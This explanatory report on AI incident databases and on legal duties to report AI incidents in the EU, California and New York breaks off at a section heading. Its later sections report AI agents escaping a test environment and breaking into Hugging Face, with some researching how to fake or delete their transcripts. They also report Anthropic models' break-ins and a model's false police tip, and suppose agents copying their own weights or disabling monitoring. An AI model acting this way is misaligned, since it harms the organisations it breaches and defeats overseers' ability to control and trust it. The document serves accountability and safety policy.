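AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and is now open to the public and accepts submissions. An older description, reposted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, lists more than 1,000 entries, which readers can filter by location, industry, technology, system, type of transparency problem and impact. In 2022, *Why We Need to Know More* compared the fields in AIAAIC and the AIID and found that AIAAIC recorded only the year of an incident, while the AIID recorded start and end dates.

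### Entries written by software

The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. It starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's description of the method, a small model discards AI-related groups that seem to involve no incident or hazard, and a larger model classifies the rest. The models then classify each article separately. If they classify two of an event's three articles as hazards, the monitor records the event as a hazard, even if it was first classified as an incident.

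Another model writes the title, summary and remaining fields from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The fields include the country, industry, affected groups, type of harm, severity and the task the AI system performed. The OECD does not verify the news reports.

The OECD's monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of roughly 33 a day. It has used its current method only since November 2024, and the OECD is gradually reclassifying older entries. Differences between the 2023 and 2026 figures may therefore partly reflect the change in method.

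The monitor publishes the model's reason for labelling each article, which makes some mistakes easy to see. In December 2025 an automatic system landed a plane safely during an emergency. The explanation in OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) classifies this as an AI incident because the system prevented harm, which is the opposite of the OECD's definition. In OECD's entry on some job losses, the explanation describes the information as "unverified and anonymous" but still counts the harm as real. The monitor also has an entry for the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus for investors, and the harm types OECD lists for it include death. These three entries can't establish an error rate, but they are a good reason to read the articles before counting the entries.

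The MIT tracker also uses a language model, but it takes its incidents from the AIID's reports rather than collecting its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's size at 1,600 incidents, classified by risk, cause and severity of harm, among other things. The tracker also rates its classifications by the quality of the information behind them.

People have labelled far fewer incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) than a language model has. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy covers about 100 incidents. The second covers nearly 300, and AIID procedures required two annotators to classify each one independently before a peer review. Sidhu and colleagues write that none of the taxonomies the AIID hosts covers the full database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, however, reports that it has used a language model to classify every incident.

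In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative tested how well eight models classified ten incidents, using labels that two experts had agreed on after discussion. Several models matched those labels for severity, risk domain and cause at least as well as the experts had matched each other before the discussion. This standard was easy to meet for severity because the experts had agreed so little. On the risk levels in the EU AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the reasoning behind those ratings and propose clearer instructions. With these clarifications, Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five taxonomies. However, the team tested it on the same ten incidents that had prompted the changes, and a larger test with new incidents could give a worse result.

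### Looking up one event

In April 2026 a fake photograph misled authorities in Daejeon, South Korea, who were searching for an escaped wolf called Neukgu. The AIID lists the event as Incident 1484 and dates it 8 April, while the OECD's entry dates it 24 April.

Both dates may be reasonable. AIID editors use the date of the event where they can, while the OECD's monitor is built from news coverage and usually adds articles to an event for only four days. The later date probably reflects a later round of coverage. Anyone who combined the two databases and matched entries by date would count the photograph twice.

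A reader who wanted to know what the AI system produced, why, whom it harmed and what anyone did afterwards would have to look in these places:

| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Description and attached reports | Summary and linked articles | The AIID's reports |
| Causes | Description; technical labels for some incidents | Summary, if the articles give a cause | Whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment |
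| Harm | Description and harmed parties | Harm type, severity and affected groups | Risk domain and severity in several categories |
| Corrective action | Description or attached responses | Summary, if the articles mention it | No separate field |

The AIID's title for the wolf photograph case describes the output as a "purportedly AI-generated image" and the harm as a misled search. The title omits the image generator, any cause beyond the photograph itself, and any corrective action. Atherton groups the case with false images and other synthetic media that people spent time checking or correcting but that had no direct fraud motive. The OECD's fields would instead sort the case by the kind of harm and the groups affected. The MIT tracker's causal categories could record that a person acted intentionally, if the reports supported this.

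The developer of the image generator could not use any of these fields to work out what to change. An investigator would need the picture, the prompt, the generator's name and version, and details of any safeguards that should have blocked or marked the image. The police might be able to get the prompt from the person who made the picture, but a newspaper has little reason to print it.

### What the press doesn't know

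Public incident databases commonly lack technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* attributes this to their reliance on public information, which usually excludes evidence such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. Causes in a model's training are even harder for journalists to discover, and OpenAI itself was unsure why GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

Often even the AI product involved is unknown. Incident 1288 in the AI Incident Database concerns fake videos, images and news articles in which Guernsey's chief minister seemed to endorse an investment. The entry describes the scam and includes the police's advice to ignore it, but lists the technology only as "unknown generative AI tools", so developers cannot use the entry to check their own models.

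Atherton and McGregor now discourage "unknown" labels because they add little and distort counts. They want editors to enter a broader class, such as "generative AI systems", or leave the specific name out. This makes the database tidier but makes cases in which nobody could identify the product harder to count. The template by Sidhu and colleagues handles this better because reporters mark some answers as unknown.

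A product name may not be enough to identify the system either. The guide warns researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. For the retailer's chatbot, that assumption would be unsafe even from one Monday to the next.

### Why the counts mislead

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents in the AIID rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. This could suggest that AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD's overview of its work also describes an "exponential increase" in incidents, but says that those reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of all incidents.

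If the number of reported incidents rises by 50 per cent while use of AI triples, the number of reported incidents per use halves. The actual rate of harm could still have risen if journalists had stopped covering familiar kinds of incident. To estimate the trend in harm, a researcher would need to know how much people used the systems and what share of incidents reached the press, and the second figure is especially hard to get.

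The OECD's chart shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to attract more attention. This doesn't prove that AI has become safer, because more stories about share prices and new data centres would lower the share even if AI caused as many injuries as before.

Editors' choices also affect the totals. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer batch came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Similar searches elsewhere would probably turn up many more cases. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

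According to the guide, public incident databases are likely to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent cases that happen inside private organisations, affect marginalised groups or look like ordinary administration. For example, a robotaxi fire in San Francisco will almost certainly make the news, but an automated system that wrongly cuts families' benefits every week in a small town may not.

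### What studies of the databases have found

Many incidents in the AIID involve deliberate misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's software classified about half of the incidents as intentional. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that the software attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period.

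In Atherton's grouping of the summer batch, 27 of the 148 incidents involved scams and impersonation and 25 involved political influence. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those were attacks by people using AI.

Both sets of figures describe incidents the press could see. A fake video has to circulate to have an effect, so journalists can find it, while a chatbot's bad medical advice may stay in one private conversation. The tracker classed only 2 per cent of incidents as happening before deployment. Outsiders seldom hear what goes wrong in a developer's own tests, and the AIID normally excludes errors that are confined to testing and have no consequences.

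*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the media coverage in the OECD's data into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and measures each theme's share over time. Some shares grew, some shrank and others fluctuated. Using shares removes the effect of overall growth in coverage, but a theme's share can fall without any improvement in that area. For example, if stories about scams double while stories about privacy stay level, privacy's share falls.

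There is less evidence on what companies do after an incident. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from AIAAIC. It found few corrective measures, and few incidents reported by the developers or the organisations using the systems. This agrees with what Allmendinger and colleagues found in US securities filings. But the number of corrective actions recorded in a database may be lower or higher than the number companies took. A newspaper may cover a scandal and miss the repair six months later, and some recorded actions may be the unkept promises that Popchanovska and colleagues warn about.

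### The editors' difficult cases

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents, with over 3,000 reports, and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Besides the Dutch benefits scandal and the car crashes, they cite technical details that even a deployer may be unable to obtain, because it may not see everything a user has given the model. The editors therefore designed records that can include doubts about the cause, the extent of the harm and the system involved, rather than wait for certainty.

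Editors still have to judge what counts as one incident, as the Kosovo cases show. One set of apparently AI-generated videos showed voters from abroad arriving at airports to support the politician Albin Kurti, and another showed them arriving to oppose him. The AIID treats these as two incidents. An editor could reasonably have recorded a single incident about fake airport videos, or a larger one about the whole election. The 2026 guide allows editors to record a campaign as one incident and its parts as separate incidents, provided that each part is useful to find separately and the editors link them. This helps readers find a particular video, but someone adding up incidents could count the same harm twice.

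Reports can also turn out to be wrong. If later evidence casts doubt on whether a video was AI-generated, the guide says editors should pause or revise the entry, and may remove it from the incident collection. Editors often use "reportedly" and "purportedly" in titles to avoid stating as fact claims they can't check.

### Publishing without permission

Editors of these databases can create an entry from a published source without anyone's consent. The retailer could refuse to comment and the AI company could keep its logs secret, but neither could stop the AIID from recording that customers had lost money. A database that depended on voluntary company reports would probably contain very little, because companies disclose few incidents. Public sources can also include accounts from people who were harmed, which may differ from the company's.

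The databases are independent, but that independence limits what they can record. In 2024, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* described the existing databases as dependent mainly on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations. Volunteers and editors can't make a company hand over a system prompt, and they can't recover a conversation that the company has deleted.

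Databases could gather better evidence without giving companies a veto. The OECD plans to accept submissions based on its reporting form and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Turri suggests a channel that removes identifying details, so that engineers could describe failures without fear of the consequences. But anonymous reports would be harder to verify, and if the fault was unusual, an engineer's teammates might still recognize who reported it.

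Turri also proposes recording AI systems in a database before anything goes wrong, which could help with some of the gaps in the AIID. If the retailer's chatbot were already on file with its model version and purpose, an editor who later received a newspaper article could compare it with that record. The record would be useful only if somebody updated it whenever the model changed.

### Numbers for events and numbers for flaws

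The AIID borrowed part of its design from computer security. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the database, names the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) as one of its inspirations. CVE gives each publicly disclosed security flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. It had more than 141,000 entries at the time.

A CVE number identifies a flaw, while a number in the AI Incident Database (AIID) identifies an event. EchoLeak, the flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, is CVE-2025-32711, and it would keep that number no matter how many companies attackers used it against. The AIID would normally file it as an issue until it harmed or nearly harmed someone. If attackers then used it successfully a thousand times, the AIID could record the attacks as one incident, a main incident with variants, or several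 separate incidents, depending on what the editors knew.

The difference matters most to people who haven't yet had a problem. A security team can search the CVE list for the software it runs, find the affected versions and install a fix. Another shop that read the AIID entry about the retailer would learn that a chatbot had misquoted a returns policy, but not whether its own chatbot was at risk, because the entry would probably lack the model version and the leftover line.

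CSET's 2024 list of databases includes a separate AI Vulnerability Database, so cataloguing AI flaws is not new. Behavioural flaws are hard to catalogue, though, because they may depend on how each customer has set up the model. The 90-day answer occurred only when the new version was combined with the old instruction. An alert about the version alone would worry thousands of shops whose prompts were fine, and an alert about the instruction would make sense only to the retailer. A useful entry would have to give the affected model versions, the kind of outdated instruction that triggers the mistake, and how often it happens, all of which the AI company could test for but a newspaper could not.

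## Legal duties to report and their effect on candour

Legislatures can require AI companies to disclose facts that journalists cannot find. The European Union and California already require this for some incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. But these laws concentrate on severe harm, so they do not cover many of the failures that developers learn most from.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

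- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have criticised many of these terms as vague.

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider knows of a possible serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The certification company AI CERTs lists the limits as two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is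 higher.

In December 2026 this duty probably has little practical effect. Article 73 has applied since 2 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But an amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting itself among the rules that lawmakers had agreed to delay.

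Even after those dates, the Act will generally cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The hiring model that has ranked older applicants lower for years could therefore stay outside the reporting duty unless its maker significantly changes the design.

The amendment also redirects some reports to the European AI Office, part of the Commission. It does so, with exceptions, when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office can inspect such a company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep data, which could preserve logs that the company would otherwise delete.

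The second duty, which is already in force, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55, as quoted by act legal, requires developers to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The chapter on these models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The deadlines of two to fifteen days come from the code of practice, so a developer that has not signed it has only the Act's looser wording to follow.

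### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that these two laws and New York's RAISE Act define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories:

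- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

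The duty falls on developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In California, they have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours and exempts the reports from its public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A new state office, DIGIT, runs the reporting system. The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

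| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who files | Provider | Developer of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
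| Content | Effects and likely cause, then root causes | Nine items in the Commission's template | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| In December 2026 | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | In force | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The state laws require very little detail in incident reports. A developer could comply in California without giving the model version, the prompt, the suspected cause or the repair. The penalties are also small by EU standards. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

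### Washington's demand

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists older laws that cover parts of the problem. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks, but alarming behaviour during a test may not trigger either requirement.

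In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to "immediately disclose" any incident with their models and to repair the damage promptly. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance, which creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance explains in detail what evidence to keep and how to investigate, but it is voluntary. The task force's demand is not a statute, although it sounds compulsory.

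"Immediately" also doesn't specify when the reporting period begins. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would not have shortened the two months before anyone noticed.

Congress may change these rules. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce incident reporting and independent audits and override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

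### What the triggers leave out

Suppose an agent in an internal test copies its own weights to an outside server, and staff delete the copy within an hour. Most developers would want a full record of that. Under the three state laws, theft of weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. The deception category might not apply either, because the agent may never have tried to hide the transfer. The EU's code of practice is wider. It gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including a model's copying of its own weights. If a firewall had blocked the transfer, the event would be a near miss and would fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm.

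Arnold and Llerena point out another problem with the deception category. To know whether an event qualifies, the developer has to establish whether the model deceived anyone and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe, which are questions an incident report should help to answer. The weakness of the other three categories is that they cover events the government will probably know about without a report, such as the deaths of fifty people.

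Internal use is a large gap in reporting duties because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable there either.

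Faults in ordinary service can also fall outside the laws. Anthropic's account of the compiler fault in Claude's servers is one of the most useful incident reports any developer has published, but the fault did not have to be reported under the state definitions because nobody died and no model escaped control.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base the trigger on whether the information is likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They think it is reasonable to require short reports on many kinds of event, and that the narrow categories in today's laws would suit more burdensome disclosures. Because applying their trigger requires judgement, they want to give agencies the power to refine it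 as the agencies learn which reports are useful.

They also list what a fuller report on an agent's escape should contain. It would describe how secure the test environment was, what prompts and incentives the agent had, and how the system differed from public versions. It would give the times of the breach, its detection and the response, and cover any similar earlier events and the conditions for restarting the model. No state law currently requires any of this.

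### Compulsory reports of near misses

One argument for making near-miss reports compulsory is that a voluntary system penalises openness. A developer that publishes a near miss attracts questions from journalists and lawmakers, while a rival that keeps quiet about the same kind of near miss does not. Compulsory reports would also let an authority see patterns across developers. If five developers each find that one of their agents reached the live internet through a badly configured test network, each may treat it as a one-off mistake. An authority with all five reports would know that such networks are a common weakness.

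It is difficult to define which incidents must be reported. AI agents make a great many small errors that something else catches, and a vague duty could overwhelm an agency with reports of blocked commands, but defining the duty narrowly could exclude new kinds of failure, which the agency most needs to hear about.

A duty to report near misses is also harder to enforce than a duty to report harm, because a near miss may leave no victim to complain and no trace outside the company. The duty could even discourage companies from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing past test runs. A developer that reviewed none would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about risk assessments and propose minimum requirements for the assessment itself. For near misses, that would mean requiring companies to search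 their logs as well as report what they find.

Reporting also takes up engineers' time while they are trying to contain a problem. This objection is weaker, because staged reporting lets a company begin with a one-line notice. For less urgent events, developers could send a combined report every few months.

A short list of events that developers must report seems the best compromise. It could include any case where an agent leaves its test environment, reaches an outside system without permission, copies model weights or disables its own monitoring, whether or not harm follows. A developer can check its logs for each of these, much as US nuclear operators work from their list of reportable events. Developers could report everything else through a voluntary channel.

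### Seven design choices

Splitting reports between two channels also fits what other industries do. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The last two columns of the table apply their framework to two hypothetical systems for AI, one for learning and one for accountability.

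| Dimension | Options | A system for learning | A system for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Prevent the next incident | Establish who is responsible |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Engineers report to a body that cannot fine anyone | Companies and victims report to a regulator |
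| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Any of them | Those the law covers |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards, situations, near misses, harm events | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing lessons across the industry | Audits and penalties |

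Wei and Heim found that reporting systems meant to serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because few people who fear a fine will voluntarily report straight to a regulator. They suggest that governments wanting both use separate systems.

*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Combining these aims may work for deaths and other severe harm, which companies would struggle to hide, but it is a poor basis for reporting near misses.

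Several reporting systems can also capture more of what happened, since no single party sees everything. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service employees supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that had also come from elsewhere. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

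The chatbot case is similar because the retailer and the AI company each hold part of the evidence, and a customer may have the only surviving copy of the conversation. In 2024, CSET proposed a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting for similar reasons.

### What GovAI would change

The most direct response to the summer's incidents came in September 2026 from Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI. Kara points out that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers themselves, even though several governments already had reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

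1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report early and candidly.
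7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth recommendation would help victims, who may not know whose agent is in their servers. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. If agents carried an identifier that outsiders could check, a victim could contact the right developer within hours. But an agent trying to avoid detection might remove the identifier, so developers would still need to search their own logs when somebody reports a break-in.

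Data preservation affects every later stage. If a company keeps logs for 30 days and detects an incident after two months, as happened with the Philadelphia tip, the relevant conversation may already be gone. The AI Office can order a company to keep data, but an order cannot restore what the company has already deleted. A law would have to specify in advance which records companies must keep and the minimum period for keeping them, and limit who can access them.

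The company writing the report also chooses the evidence, a separate weakness that independent investigation would address. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents was voluntary and began with incomplete transcripts. GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. A compulsory investigation would need people with the right skills, who are scarce and often have ties to the companies concerned.

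None of the templates described earlier has a field for evidence that a repair worked, and the seventh recommendation addresses this gap. An authority could ask for the number of test runs before and after the change, and check six months later whether the fix was still in place. Without the later check, a promise to fix something would be enough to satisfy the law.

### Systems below the frontier

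Most of these proposals still concern the few companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law misses much of the danger from agents. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device. They also point to hundreds of thousands of downloaded agent tools, half of them designed for unconstrained environments.

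A threshold based on training compute reflects how expensive a model was to make, but a cheaper model with access to a bank account may do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would therefore consider how autonomous a system is, where it runs and which tools it can use. On those criteria, the retailer's refund agent would deserve more attention than its chatbot, even if both used the same model.

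They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot see what that copy does, so a duty on the developer alone would produce no report. Reporting by deployers would help, but a small business cannot run a 72-hour legal process for every wrong answer. Simple forms and a high threshold for compulsory reports would keep the burden reasonable.

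Their memo also describes a problem that more reporting would not solve. Reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and no reliable methods exist to prevent this. A deployer could file an honest report that relied on an agent's false account of what it did.

### Why frankness is expensive

Companies have a more ordinary reason to leave things out. Consider two accounts the retailer might give of its chatbot:

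> An outdated instruction interacted with an update to a third-party model.

> Nobody was responsible for removing seasonal instructions. A colleague suggested in March that we test the chatbot after every model update, and we decided against it to save money.

Both accounts could be true. Another shop could learn much more from the second, and so could a lawyer for the forty customers, because it shows the retailer knew of the risk and chose not to act.

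A frank report is valuable to other developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a company that revises its safety levels or emergency plans after learning about a new capability or risk elsewhere. But as Hoefer observes, a record of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew would be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in the report may still help someone prove a case.

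Attackers also read incident reports. If a report quotes the text that made an agent switch off its logging, they can try the same text on any customer who has not yet received the fix. It is sensible to withhold such details for a few weeks, but concealing the problem itself is much harder to justify, because customers need to know that they should turn the agent off.

Companies have an incentive to keep their reports short. A $1 million fine for saying too little may seem small beside a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions, and a report that contains only a date and a brief summary may be legal. However, Merken and Scarcella note that the US Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for deceptive practices if it conceals known dangers while misrepresenting its systems as safe.

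### Safe harbours and confidential reports

"Safe harbour" rules vary in how much they protect a company that reports, and the objections depend on which version a law adopts. The narrowest version bars an authority from using the report itself as evidence when it imposes a penalty. A broader version reduces or cancels the fine for a company that reports promptly. The broadest would also stop injured people from suing over the incident.

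The broadest protection from liability would be unfair. If the forty customers lost their right to sue because the retailer had reported the incident, they would bear the loss while everyone else benefited from the lesson. The retailer would also have less reason to test the chatbot. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a narrower protection that covers only liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. It also proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests independent auditors could help detect.

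Even narrow protection can shield a negligent company. It might put its most damaging emails into a report and then argue that nobody may use them in court. The law can prevent this by protecting only what the company wrote for the report. Emails, logs and test results that already existed would remain available to courts and regulators under the usual rules. The retailer's sentence about March would be protected, but a customer's lawyer could still ask for the colleague's original message.

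Aviation has the best-known working example. Since 1976 the US space agency, NASA, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in reports of unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. NASA removes the names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for a violation it discovers in some other way, if the person:

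- sent NASA a report within ten days;
- broke the rule inadvertently, not deliberately;
- did not commit a crime or cause an accident;
- has had no other violation on record in the past five years.

These conditions address much of the objection about negligence. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace by mistake risks little by reporting it, but one who does so on purpose gets no protection. The body receiving the reports also has no power to punish anyone. Accidents go through a separate, compulsory system, so confidential reports do not replace accountability for serious harm.

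The aviation model would need changes for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who made the report. But only a few companies train frontier models, and a report about an agent that filed real visa applications would identify its developer to anyone who follows the news. Companies also have lawyers who can decide which facts to volunteer, and "inadvertent" is hard to apply to a firm in which one employee warned of a danger and another ignored the warning. Confidential reporting may therefore suit individual engineers, and the many shops and hospitals that deploy AI, better than it suits the largest developers.

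It would be more practical for those developers to write two versions of a report. The confidential version would include the exact prompts, security weaknesses and internal decisions. The public version would describe the behaviour, affected versions, harm and fix. An independent reviewer should compare the two, because the public version could otherwise become advertising.

New York's law protects the confidential version, but it exempts reports from public records requests, so the public has no right to see any of them. Other authorities might not see them either. Arnold and Llerena worry about information staying inside a state agency with limited authority, and they criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can share. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through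 a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information among themselves about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it was unclear how they used the agreement in practice. This sharing can spread a warning quickly without helping attackers, but a shop that pays to use one of the models benefits only if a developer passes the warning on.

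## What developers reported about their agents' incidents in 2026

A developer that reports an incident publicly can warn its competitors as well as its customers. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Within a day it had found three break-ins by its Claude models that it had missed, and the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

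### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped during a cybersecurity test by using a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI called the breach a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

Much of what is known about the agents' behaviour comes from the later outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. OpenAI's disclosure, as Anthropic summarises it, mentions several models, while the investigators counted 700 agents that joined the attack. These can both be right, because hundreds of copies of one model can run at once. An incident report should state how many models were involved, so the developer knows which to retrain, and how many copies were running, because every copy has to be contained.

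OpenAI's main fixes were to the agents' environment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* also treats the breach as a matter of containment more than of an attacker, and argues that long-established security practice still decides how such incidents turn out. Poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company, so the record needs a separate entry for the cause of the attack.

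California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a report. No public account mentions the deaths, injuries or huge damage that three of the law's four categories require. The fourth category, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out because some agents had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts. But research alone is not deception, and the event would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

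OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, and commentators disagree about whether it had to. The EU's code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a developer's models, and this looks like one. But the breach began in an internal test, and a lawyer could argue that duties tied to models on the EU market don't cover such tests. The notification is weak evidence of a duty, since a cautious company may report an event voluntarily. An AI safety group has sued OpenAI over the breach, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

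### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

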